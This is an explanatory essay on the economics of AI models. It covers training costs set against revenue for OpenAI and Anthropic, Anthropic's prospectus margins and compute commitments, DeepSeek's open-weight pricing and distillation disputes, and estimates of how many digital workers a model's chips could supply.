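*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes Amodei's example of three models that cost $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to train, each of which brings in twice its cost. Suppose that the developer trains each model in one year and sells it in the next, and that income is counted after running costs. The fourth year below, in which the developer stops raising its training budget, is an addition to the example.

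| Year | Income from last year's model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

This company loses more money each year until its budget stops growing, even though it doubles its money on every model. Accounting rules favour counting by the year, since companies must deduct most research spending in the year they spend it, whereas they can spread the cost of a factory over the years they use it. Amodei in effect treats a model as a factory, setting its training cost against the revenue it later earns.

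From the annual results, investors can see how much cash the company needs, which is $8.9 billion by the end of the third year. From the result for each model, they can see whether the investment in it was worth making, but only after the model has finished selling. By then the company has already spent ten times as much on the next one. If the $10 billion model brought in only $5 billion, the loss would be more than four times the combined profit of the first two models.

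Amodei accepts that this could happen. He says that if models stopped improving, the business would take a one-time loss and then return to its earlier size. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* adds that the twofold return may not hold as training gets more expensive, or if free open-weight models catch up within six months.

Using the average-cost formula from the first section, a model repays its training cost, F, when (P – m) × Q is at least F, where P is the average price of an hour of the model's work. The developer keeps P – m from each hour after paying to run the model. Q is the number of hours the developer sells, which depends on how long customers keep using the model.

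### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied this test to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They wrote the study for Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what one model earns, so they counted everything the company sold during those four months, including older models. They raised their estimate of running costs in March 2026 after hearing from people who knew more about the company's finances.

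Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's revenue from two reported figures. OpenAI first took in more than $1 billion in a month in July 2025, and by December it was taking in about $1.7 billion a month. Steady growth between the two gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month. They based running costs on a report that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33% on computing in 2025, meaning that it kept 33 cents of each dollar after paying for the computing that served its users. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies running costs of about $8.8 billion. They assigned part of this to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue.

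| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to run the models | $4 billion |
| Staff outside research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

OpenAI's gross profit was about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Sevilla and colleagues put the likely range at 25% to 45%, compared with 60% to 80% for most software companies. OpenAI roughly broke even after paying for salaries, marketing and offices, but before paying for research. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an old agreement. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because it divides up the income and doesn't change what the models cost to run.

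The 30% margin follows largely from the reported 33%, which was an input to the calculation. The study adds a comparison with research spending. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion for research computing, $4.6 billion for staff and about $1 billion for data. About 35% of the total fell between the release of o3, an earlier model, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI therefore spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch and made $2 billion in gross profit in the four months after it.

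At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues write that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months and that OpenAI replaced it after four.

The weak point of this estimate is the choice of which research to count. Some of the $5 billion helped to produce later models, and if only 40% of it is attributed to GPT-5, the model broke even. But GPT-5 also drew on OpenAI's work on o1 and o3, and the $5 billion excludes research before April. Sevilla and colleagues also added GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, to the calculation. By about the end of February 2026, the two models had earned a combined gross profit of $4 billion, against research costs of more than $7 billion. Another three months of sales might have closed the gap.

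Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's running costs, so its margin on paying customers alone would have been 60% or more. Even at that margin, gross profit would have been no more than about $4 billion, less than OpenAI spent on research. OpenAI can't simply drop its free users, because some of them later become paying customers. It has begun showing them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

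### What counts as the training cost

Whether a model looks profitable depends on how much research is counted in its cost. The lowest estimate includes only the final training run. Denain and Wu put final runs at just under a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the share was the same in 2025, all of that year's final runs together cost about $800 million. GPT-5's gross profit was more than twice that. But the GPT-5 study is right to include failed experiments too, as the drug studies do, even though nobody can say exactly which failures belong to which model.

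Running the models is the other large use of computing. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on computing to run models and $8.3 billion on computing for research. Anthropic spent a larger share on research. Sevilla and colleagues report that in December 2025 the company projected a gross margin of around 40%, which on that year's revenue of $4.6 billion means running costs of roughly $2.7 billion. Its total computing bill was a little over $7 billion, judging by figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, and in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). That leaves about $4.5 billion, most of it presumably for research.

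The gross margin determines whether revenue from customers can pay for all this research. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* makes the optimists' argument. A company might rent 100 chips for $100 and use 50 to serve customers and 50 for research. If its gross margin is 50%, serving customers costs $50 and brings in $100, which is enough to pay for all 100 chips.

By the same arithmetic, **a company's revenue covers its computing bill if its gross margin is at least as large as the share of computing it spends on research.** To break even with a margin of 30%, the company would have to use 70 of its 100 chips for customers, which would leave 30 for research.

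Rapid growth upsets this balance. Suppose the company expects to have 300 chips next year and to use half of them for customers. If it wants to do as much research this year as it will do serving next year, it needs 150 research chips now, but it has only 100 chips in total. So it spends more on research than its customers can pay for, and investors make up the difference. On this view, rapid growth causes the losses, and they would disappear once growth slowed, as in the fourth year of the first table. That is true only if the margin holds up, and slower growth might well bring stronger price competition.

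### What Anthropic's 85% margin measures

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results a week later. The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are far better evidence than press leaks, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses.

The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* comes from the prospectus and matches Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in those six months and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers, which leaves 85 cents of every dollar. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 12 cents. Within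 a year, revenue had grown fourteenfold, while the cost of serving customers had a little more than doubled.

The 85% gross margin leaves out the cost of research. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half-year was about $8.9 billion, by Sacra's figures, and deducting all of it leaves 45 cents of each dollar of revenue. After salaries and every other operating cost, the company lost 4 cents on each dollar. The gross margin shows that a running copy earns far more than it costs to run, but not whether the model has repaid its training.

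The rule about margins and research helps to explain what changed:

| Company and period | Gross margin | Share of computing not used to serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 40% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | about 73% |

In 2025 neither company's revenue covered its computing costs. Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026 because its margin had more than doubled, although it was devoting an even larger share of its computing to research. The two companies' margins aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's figure includes the large cost of serving free users and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

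### Revenue for each dollar of computing

Anthropic prefers a measure it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all its spending on computing and infrastructure, including research. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company took in about 40 cents for each dollar of this spending in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it made its first operating profit, $974 million, after paying for research on its next models. In the terms of Amodei's example, revenue from last year's models covered the cost of developing next year's.

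Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. Revenue rose by 47% to $17 billion, but computing costs rose by more than three-quarters to $9.9 billion. Compared with the second quarter, Anthropic took in an extra $5.4 billion and spent an extra $4.3 billion on computing, which is only about $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of computing.

Anthropic blamed the loss on how it bought computing. Of the $9.9 billion, $5 billion went on short-term rentals, which the company says cost "significantly more" than capacity it reserves years ahead, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Chips were scarce, and Anthropic paid more to get them quickly. Some of that computing probably also went into research for models that will sell later, in which case the third quarter looks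 worse than it was.

Price cuts had a smaller effect. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without the lower prices and discounts, the ratio would have been about 1.78, still well below 2.08.

The third quarter ended with an operating loss of $567 million. That includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which involved no cash and had nothing to do with the cost of AI. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. (The company's much larger net losses, $80.7 billion in the first half of the year alone, come mostly from an accounting rule. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes it had given investors to convert into shares, and it had to record the increase as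 a loss.)

### A file that lasts and a product that doesn't

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September, according to Lorica. Older models therefore earned less than $3.4 billion. In the first quarter, when they were nearly all that Anthropic offered, its revenue was $4.7 billion. Customers were therefore spending less on the older models than two quarters earlier, even though their total spending with Anthropic had more than tripled.

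Those models worked as well in September as they had in March, because weights don't wear out, and Anthropic could have kept copying them for as long as it had chips. They lost customers because better models were on sale, often from Anthropic itself.

The invented model from the first section shows the effect on costs. It costs $1 billion to train and $2 an hour to run, so at $3 an hour its developer has to sell a billion hours to break even. At 100 million hours a month, that takes ten months. If a better model replaces it after four, the developer has sold 400 million hours and recovered only $400 million of the training cost. To break even on those hours, it would have had to charge $4.50 an hour.

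The developer then has to train another model to stay in business. If every model costs $1 billion to train and lasts four months, training costs $3 billion a year. Although each model is trained only once, the company keeps paying for training as long as it competes. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

A model with a short life can still avoid a loss if its sales are large enough. Anthropic's recent models brought in more than $13.5 billion in the third quarter. In the six months before that, the company spent about $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers. If research staff, data and other costs brought the research bill to $11 billion, about the same proportion as at OpenAI, the models would have earned that back in roughly three months at a gross margin of 85%. At a margin of 50%, which allows for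 expensive short-term chips, they would have needed about five months. This calculation is rough; a similar one gives ten months for GPT-5.

It also overstates what the new models added, because Anthropic's older models would have earned much of that money if the company had released nothing. How much depends on its rivals. If OpenAI and Google had also released nothing, most customers might have stayed with the older models, but with rivals releasing better ones, many would have left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's.

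So each developer's research shortens the time that the others' models sell. If all of them slowed down, each model would sell for longer and the industry would need less training for the same revenue. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers, and holding a finished model back for further checks is expensive for the same reason. Lorica similarly argues that Anthropic could raise its profit for a while by cutting research, but that this would give competitors a chance to get ahead.

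### Paying for chips before the customers arrive

To avoid expensive short-term computing, Anthropic reserves capacity years ahead. By November 2026 it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

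Anthropic can escape some of these commitments. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that about $213.8 billion comes with rights to cancel or with conditions not yet met, such as a partner raising the money to build a data centre. But Tully counted $630 billion in major contracts in the first version of the prospectus and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

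At the end of September, Anthropic had customer contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what it owes for computing over the following year. Most of its customers pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

These commitments turn much of the cost of running copies into a second fixed cost, on top of training. A company that rents chips by the hour can give some back when customers leave, so its running cost falls with its sales. A company that has committed to paying for chips regardless of demand gains more from high sales and loses more in a slump.

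Anthropic's commitments of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 come to about $105 billion a year if spread evenly. It would need annual revenue of about $180 billion to keep the third quarter's ratio of 1.72, and about $220 billion to return to 2.08. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

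Optimists think Anthropic can earn back its training costs. Its revenue tripled or more in the two quarters to September, so another tripling in four years seems plausible. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, judges that the company looks able to become reliably profitable, though the prospectus leaves open whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing. It can also afford some mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so investors had so far financed surprisingly little of its spending. In November it sought more money from investors, offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

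Sceptics doubt that the customers of the next few years will resemble those of 2026. Lorica notes that programmers took up AI unusually quickly, and that cheaper software often leads companies to order more of it. An insurer, by contrast, has the same number of claims however fast it can process them. Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's coding tools may already be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. Lorica adds that 5% to 7% of recent revenue came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules, and that the company can't count on keeping that money.

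Anthropic's margin in early 2026 was high enough to pay for a great deal of research, so the optimists are right that AI companies don't all lose money on every customer. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a model earns back its training cost. Anthropic has had only one quarter of operating profit, and the next quarter showed how quickly a rush for chips can erase it. The GPT-5 result is also a poor guide to 2026, because it comes from a company with many free users and a much lower margin.

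AI may change the calculation by doing more of the research. Mowshowitz describes using models to build better models as the core of Anthropic's business plan. That could make each new model cheaper to develop, but it could also shorten the time for which each one sells. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach a threshold it calls dramatically accelerated progress, which 吕 explains as making two years of progress in one, measured against the average pace of 2018 to 2024. If rivals sped up too, a model that would have sold for six months might sell for only three months, giving its developer half as long to earn back the cost.

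## DeepSeek and the falling price of running a model

OpenAI and Anthropic can charge far more than a copy costs to run because nobody else has their weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can sell the same model. DeepSeek's prices therefore give some idea of what an AI model's work costs when the seller can't charge for the training.

### From V3 to V4.1

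DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) traces DeepSeek's price competition with American developers to R1's release.

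| Model | Released | Weights used per token | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | $1.10, after an introductory discount |
| R1 | January 2025 | 37 billion | $2.19 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | $0.42 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | $0.28, then $0.66 to $1.32 from August |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | $3.48, cut within days to $0.87, then $1.98 to $3.96 from August |
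| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | $0.60 to $1.20 |

(Since August 2026 DeepSeek has charged double during seven peak hours each weekday.)

The V4 models come with the MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the leading models. In September, less than five months after releasing V4-Pro, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the smaller V4.1-Flash beat it on performance, cost and speed, and began sending all V4-Pro requests to the newer model.

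### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which the company calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to the main stage of training, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek stated that the figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of training the R1-series model that some of V3's reasoning ability came from.

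V3 was cheap to train. Its final run took about a tenth of the computing of Meta's Llama 3, the next best open model at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). That is a fairer comparison than the one many commentators made, between the $5.6 million cost of the final run and the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek as a whole spent more than $5.6 million. The final run used 2,048 chips for about two months, whereas HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* cites reports that DeepSeek had tens of thousands. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, roughly 10% to 23%, that research computing would have cost $25 million to $58 million, excluding staff.

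In a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. This figure is even easier to misread because it leaves out the cost of building V3.

V4-Pro's main training run would have cost roughly $16 million at V3's cost per operation. The computing needed for training grows with the number of active weights times the number of tokens. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the run was about three times as large as V3's. The true cost depends on which chips DeepSeek used and what it paid for them.

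### Why open weights push prices towards running cost

The average-cost formula, AC = F/Q + m, shows what happens when a developer gives its weights away. The hypothetical model from the first section costs $1 billion to train and $2 an hour to run, so its developer must charge $3 an hour to break even over a billion hours.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights and charges $3. A hosting company, which rents out the use of models on its own chips, downloads the weights for free. Its F is zero, so its average cost is m, or $2. It charges $2.80 and takes the developer's customers. A second host charges $2.50, and a third $2.20. Each can gain by undercutting the others until the price is close to $2. The developer has to match that price or lose its customers, and at $2 it recovers none of the billion. The hosts can win without being any better at running the model because they never paid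 to train it, just as Indian drug makers could undercut companies that had paid for the original trials.

The price may stay above the cost of running the model for two reasons. First, the developer may run its own model more cheaply than other hosts can. If it can do so for $1.50 an hour, it can charge just under $2, keep almost 50 cents and recover the training cost after about two billion hours. Second, chips may be scarce. If customers want more hours than the hosts can supply, the price rises above $2 until some customers drop out. The extra money then goes to whoever has chips, which may not be the developer.

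Hosts do copy DeepSeek's models. On 8 October 2026, four weeks after V4.1-Flash came out, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies selling it, including Morph, which charged $0.42 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's lowest price was $0.60. For the April version of V4-Pro, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 19 sellers, including the Chinese technology company Baidu, which charged $0.34, a tenth of DeepSeek's original price. Some hosts may be selling at a loss to attract customers, and some compress the weights to save memory, which can make the model slightly worse.

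DeepSeek has raised its own prices as well as cut them. Three days after launching V4-Pro, it cut the model's price by 75%. The discount was meant to be temporary, but *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) found it still in place in early August. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its peak-hour prices to more than four times the old level. It said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). DeepSeek seems to be short of chips, since the cheaper off-peak rate encourages customers to move work to quieter hours.

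*DeepSeek Unveils V4.1 Flash Model With Architectural Upgrades* describes the September price cuts as effectively reversing the August rise. That is about right for off-peak input tokens, but output tokens still cost more than twice as much as in July, even off-peak.

### How fast the price of a given ability has fallen

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $60 per million output tokens. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. The price of the best models has hardly changed, but the price of doing what GPT-4 could do has fallen steeply.

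Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of reaching several levels of performance on standard tests, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. For each level, it identified the cheapest model that qualified at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the tests and levels, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. After one year, work that had cost $100 would cost about $11 at the slowest rate and about 11 cents at the fastest.

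The figure of 900 is a poor guide to future price falls. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so they were measured over short periods. Developers may also train small models to do well on popular tests without making them equally good at other work. Epoch AI measured the price per token, and a cheap model that writes five times as many tokens saves less than that price suggests. Epoch AI's later summary gives a more cautious figure, a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

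More recently, *DeepSeek-V4* reported that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, performed comparably on reasoning tests to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025 at $14 per million output tokens. Less than five months later, in April 2026, V4-Flash cost $0.28, one-fiftieth as much. The results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and V4-Flash needs a lot of tokens to reach those scores. By late August, the price rise had narrowed the gap to a factor of 11 to 21.

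American developers have cut prices too. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the day before DeepSeek updated V4-Flash at the end of July, OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% to $1.20.

### Smaller models, better chips, better software or thinner margins?

Several changes have lowered prices at once, and they differ in how long they can continue.

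First, smaller models have become more capable. V4-Flash uses about a third as many weights per token as V3.2, but its base version does better on most of DeepSeek's tests. Using fewer weights makes each token cheaper to produce.

Better design also lowers the cost of long tasks. A model working through a large set of documents must keep a record of what it has read, which takes up scarce memory. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for this record, even though it uses more weights. V4.1-Flash cut the memory further. DeepSeek credits this design for its September price cuts, and the effect is largest for text the model has already processed and stored. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, gives the example of a program that refers back to the same 500,000 tokens 100 times, which would cost $0.15 with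 V4.1-Flash outside peak hours and $25 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

The contribution of chips is harder to isolate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work, thanks to some mix of better-suited chips and better software. But buyers have also bid up chip prices. Sarı reports that rents for the newest chips more than doubled in two years, which cancels part of the gain.

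Some of the sharpest price cuts came from thinner margins. The cost of running V4-Pro could not have fallen 75% in three days, so DeepSeek must have chosen to earn less on each token or to lose money. A seller can make only one or two cuts like that before its price reaches its running cost, but smaller models and better software can keep lowering that cost.

Some analysts think the cheapest models already sell below cost. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a research note for the investment data firm PitchBook, estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to run, and concludes that anyone charging $4.25 is losing money. But Rolfes applies the same running cost to every model, large or small. Dozens of hosts sell V4.1-Flash, and many have no advertising or cloud business to cover losses. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion weights per token, so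 it is probably much cheaper to run than a leading model.

### Copying the ability without the file

A company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Without access to the weights, an imitator can send a strong model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones.

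DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into six smaller ones, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead, it solved 47%. Distillation can therefore reduce both parts of the average cost, because the imitator spends less on training and a small model that is cheap to run can gain some of a large one's ability.

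Buying the answers costs little compared with training a leading model. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly drew from Claude contained 2,000 output tokens, priced at $25 per million, the whole set would have cost $650,000. The imitator still needs a capable starting model, chips and staff who know what to ask.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That April, the House Select Committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done so unlawfully. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Two months later, MeriTalk reported that the White House had alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

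DeepSeek has answered only part of this. In material published with the *Nature* paper, it said that V3's main training data came from ordinary web pages. Some of those pages contained text written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately added any. That reply came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address it. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called a later congressional inquiry political, which doesn't address the accusation either.

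The accusations are plausible, but distillation can't explain all of DeepSeek's success. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its own small models. Distillation also doesn't account for the memory savings in V4, which come from a design that DeepSeek has published and other companies can inspect.

### Why the best models still cost so much

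In September 2026, according to Franzen, a million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 5, $20 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.60 from V4.1-Flash outside peak hours. Customers paid about 40 times as much for Opus 5 as for V4.1-Flash, although a free model was only months behind Opus 5.

Part of the explanation is that the price of tokens can be a small part of what a task costs. If a model succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average. With c as the cost of an attempt and L as the cost of dealing with a failure:

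cost of a finished task = (c + L × (1 – p)) / p

Rolfes applies this to a task with 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. An attempt costs $0.60 with Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier version of Opus at the same price, and about $0.13 with Meta's Muse Spark. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and each failure costs $17 in employee time, a completed task costs an average of $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

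Rolfes assumed the success rates rather than measuring them, and the result depends heavily on them. Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. But cutting the prices of the cheapest models does little to make them more competitive for this kind of work. At off-peak prices, V4.1-Flash costs less than two cents per attempt, yet it would still have to succeed 87% of the time to match Opus. Cutting the price of an attempt by almost nine-tenths lowers the required success rate by about half a percentage point.

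If a computer can check each answer automatically and failed attempts do no harm, V4.1-Flash would be cheaper than Opus even if it succeeded only once in 40 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that misinterprets a task often does so again when it retries.

The size of the lead also matters, because a leading developer can charge high prices only for work that free, open-weight models still do badly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one of the fields where the best model is worth paying extra for.

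So far the pressure has affected developers unevenly. Rolfes wrote in July that it would mean a price war if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of its main model by 15% or more by the end of August. By 10 September OpenAI was charging a third less for Sol's output than in July, while Anthropic had not changed the price of its Opus models.

### Who pays for training when the weights are free

American companies have adopted Chinese models widely enough to worry Congress. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

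Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies pay for computing but have paid the models' developers nothing. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only when an outside programmer identified the underlying model.

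The committees say the Chinese state is largely paying for the training. They write that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* suggests that China benefits in return as cheap models spread through its factories and logistics networks, because the data from that use helps to improve later models.

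Private investors pay as well. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek's early work, and by August 2026 the company was raising a large amount of money and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors will want to know how a company that gives away its models can earn a return. It can sell the models' output, as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do, but it must compete with everyone else who hosts them. It could also stop giving everything away. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

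The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to install but which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that China was using state money to eliminate competition. The experts in *Global Times* said in response to the earlier inquiry that such measures would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

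The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is built into a larger system, could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Nobody in China can withdraw a file that DoorDash has already downloaded, or raise the price of running it on American servers. American companies do depend on Chinese developers for the next model. If those developers stopped publishing their weights, the companies could keep the copies they had, but these would fall further behind each month.

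The committees' main remedy is an American open-weight model that is as good and as cheap. Its developer would face the same difficulty as DeepSeek, because any host could sell the model without helping to pay for its training. A company might pay for it to support another business, such as selling chips or cloud computing. Otherwise the money would probably have to come from taxpayers.

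## How many workers one model could be: the OpenAI estimate

A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights for free can run only as many copies as its chips allow. OpenAI faces the same limit with its closed models, and it also needs chips to train new ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could do as much work as 7 million people, with a likely range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate counts only tasks that the models were able to do.

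### Why the chips that train a model can run so many copies

For each token a model reads or writes, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A model with N active weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token. In training, the chips do this calculation and then work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes 6N for each token of training text, or 6ND for D tokens. Dividing one by the other gives the number of tokens that the same amount of computing could produce:

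6ND / 2N = 3D

If a developer trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days, the training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 × 10²² a day. Generating each token with the finished model takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the same chips could generate 300 billion tokens a day.

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size. A model ten times as large needs ten times as many chips to train on the same text in 100 days, but each copy also takes ten times as much computing power to run. Training on more text or in less time would raise the number of copies, because either would take more chips.

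Epoch AI converts tokens into workers by estimating how many tokens match one person's working day. One method estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The other uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

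| Tokens in a working day | Digital workers from 300 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (thinking speed) | 1.25 million |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 375,000 |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 37,500 |

The METR figures are the better guide for programming, because they are based on the tokens a model actually used. They may be too high for other work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a person's thinking time.

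The table assumes that chips run copies as efficiently as they train a model. They are usually less efficient at running copies, because they spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed when they run models, while *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes 30% to 40% for training. If a cluster reaches 40% in training and 10% when running copies, the estimate in the first row falls from 1.25 million workers to about 310,000.

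Long tasks reduce the number further, because an agent with a large set of program files in its context uses memory that could have held many short conversations.

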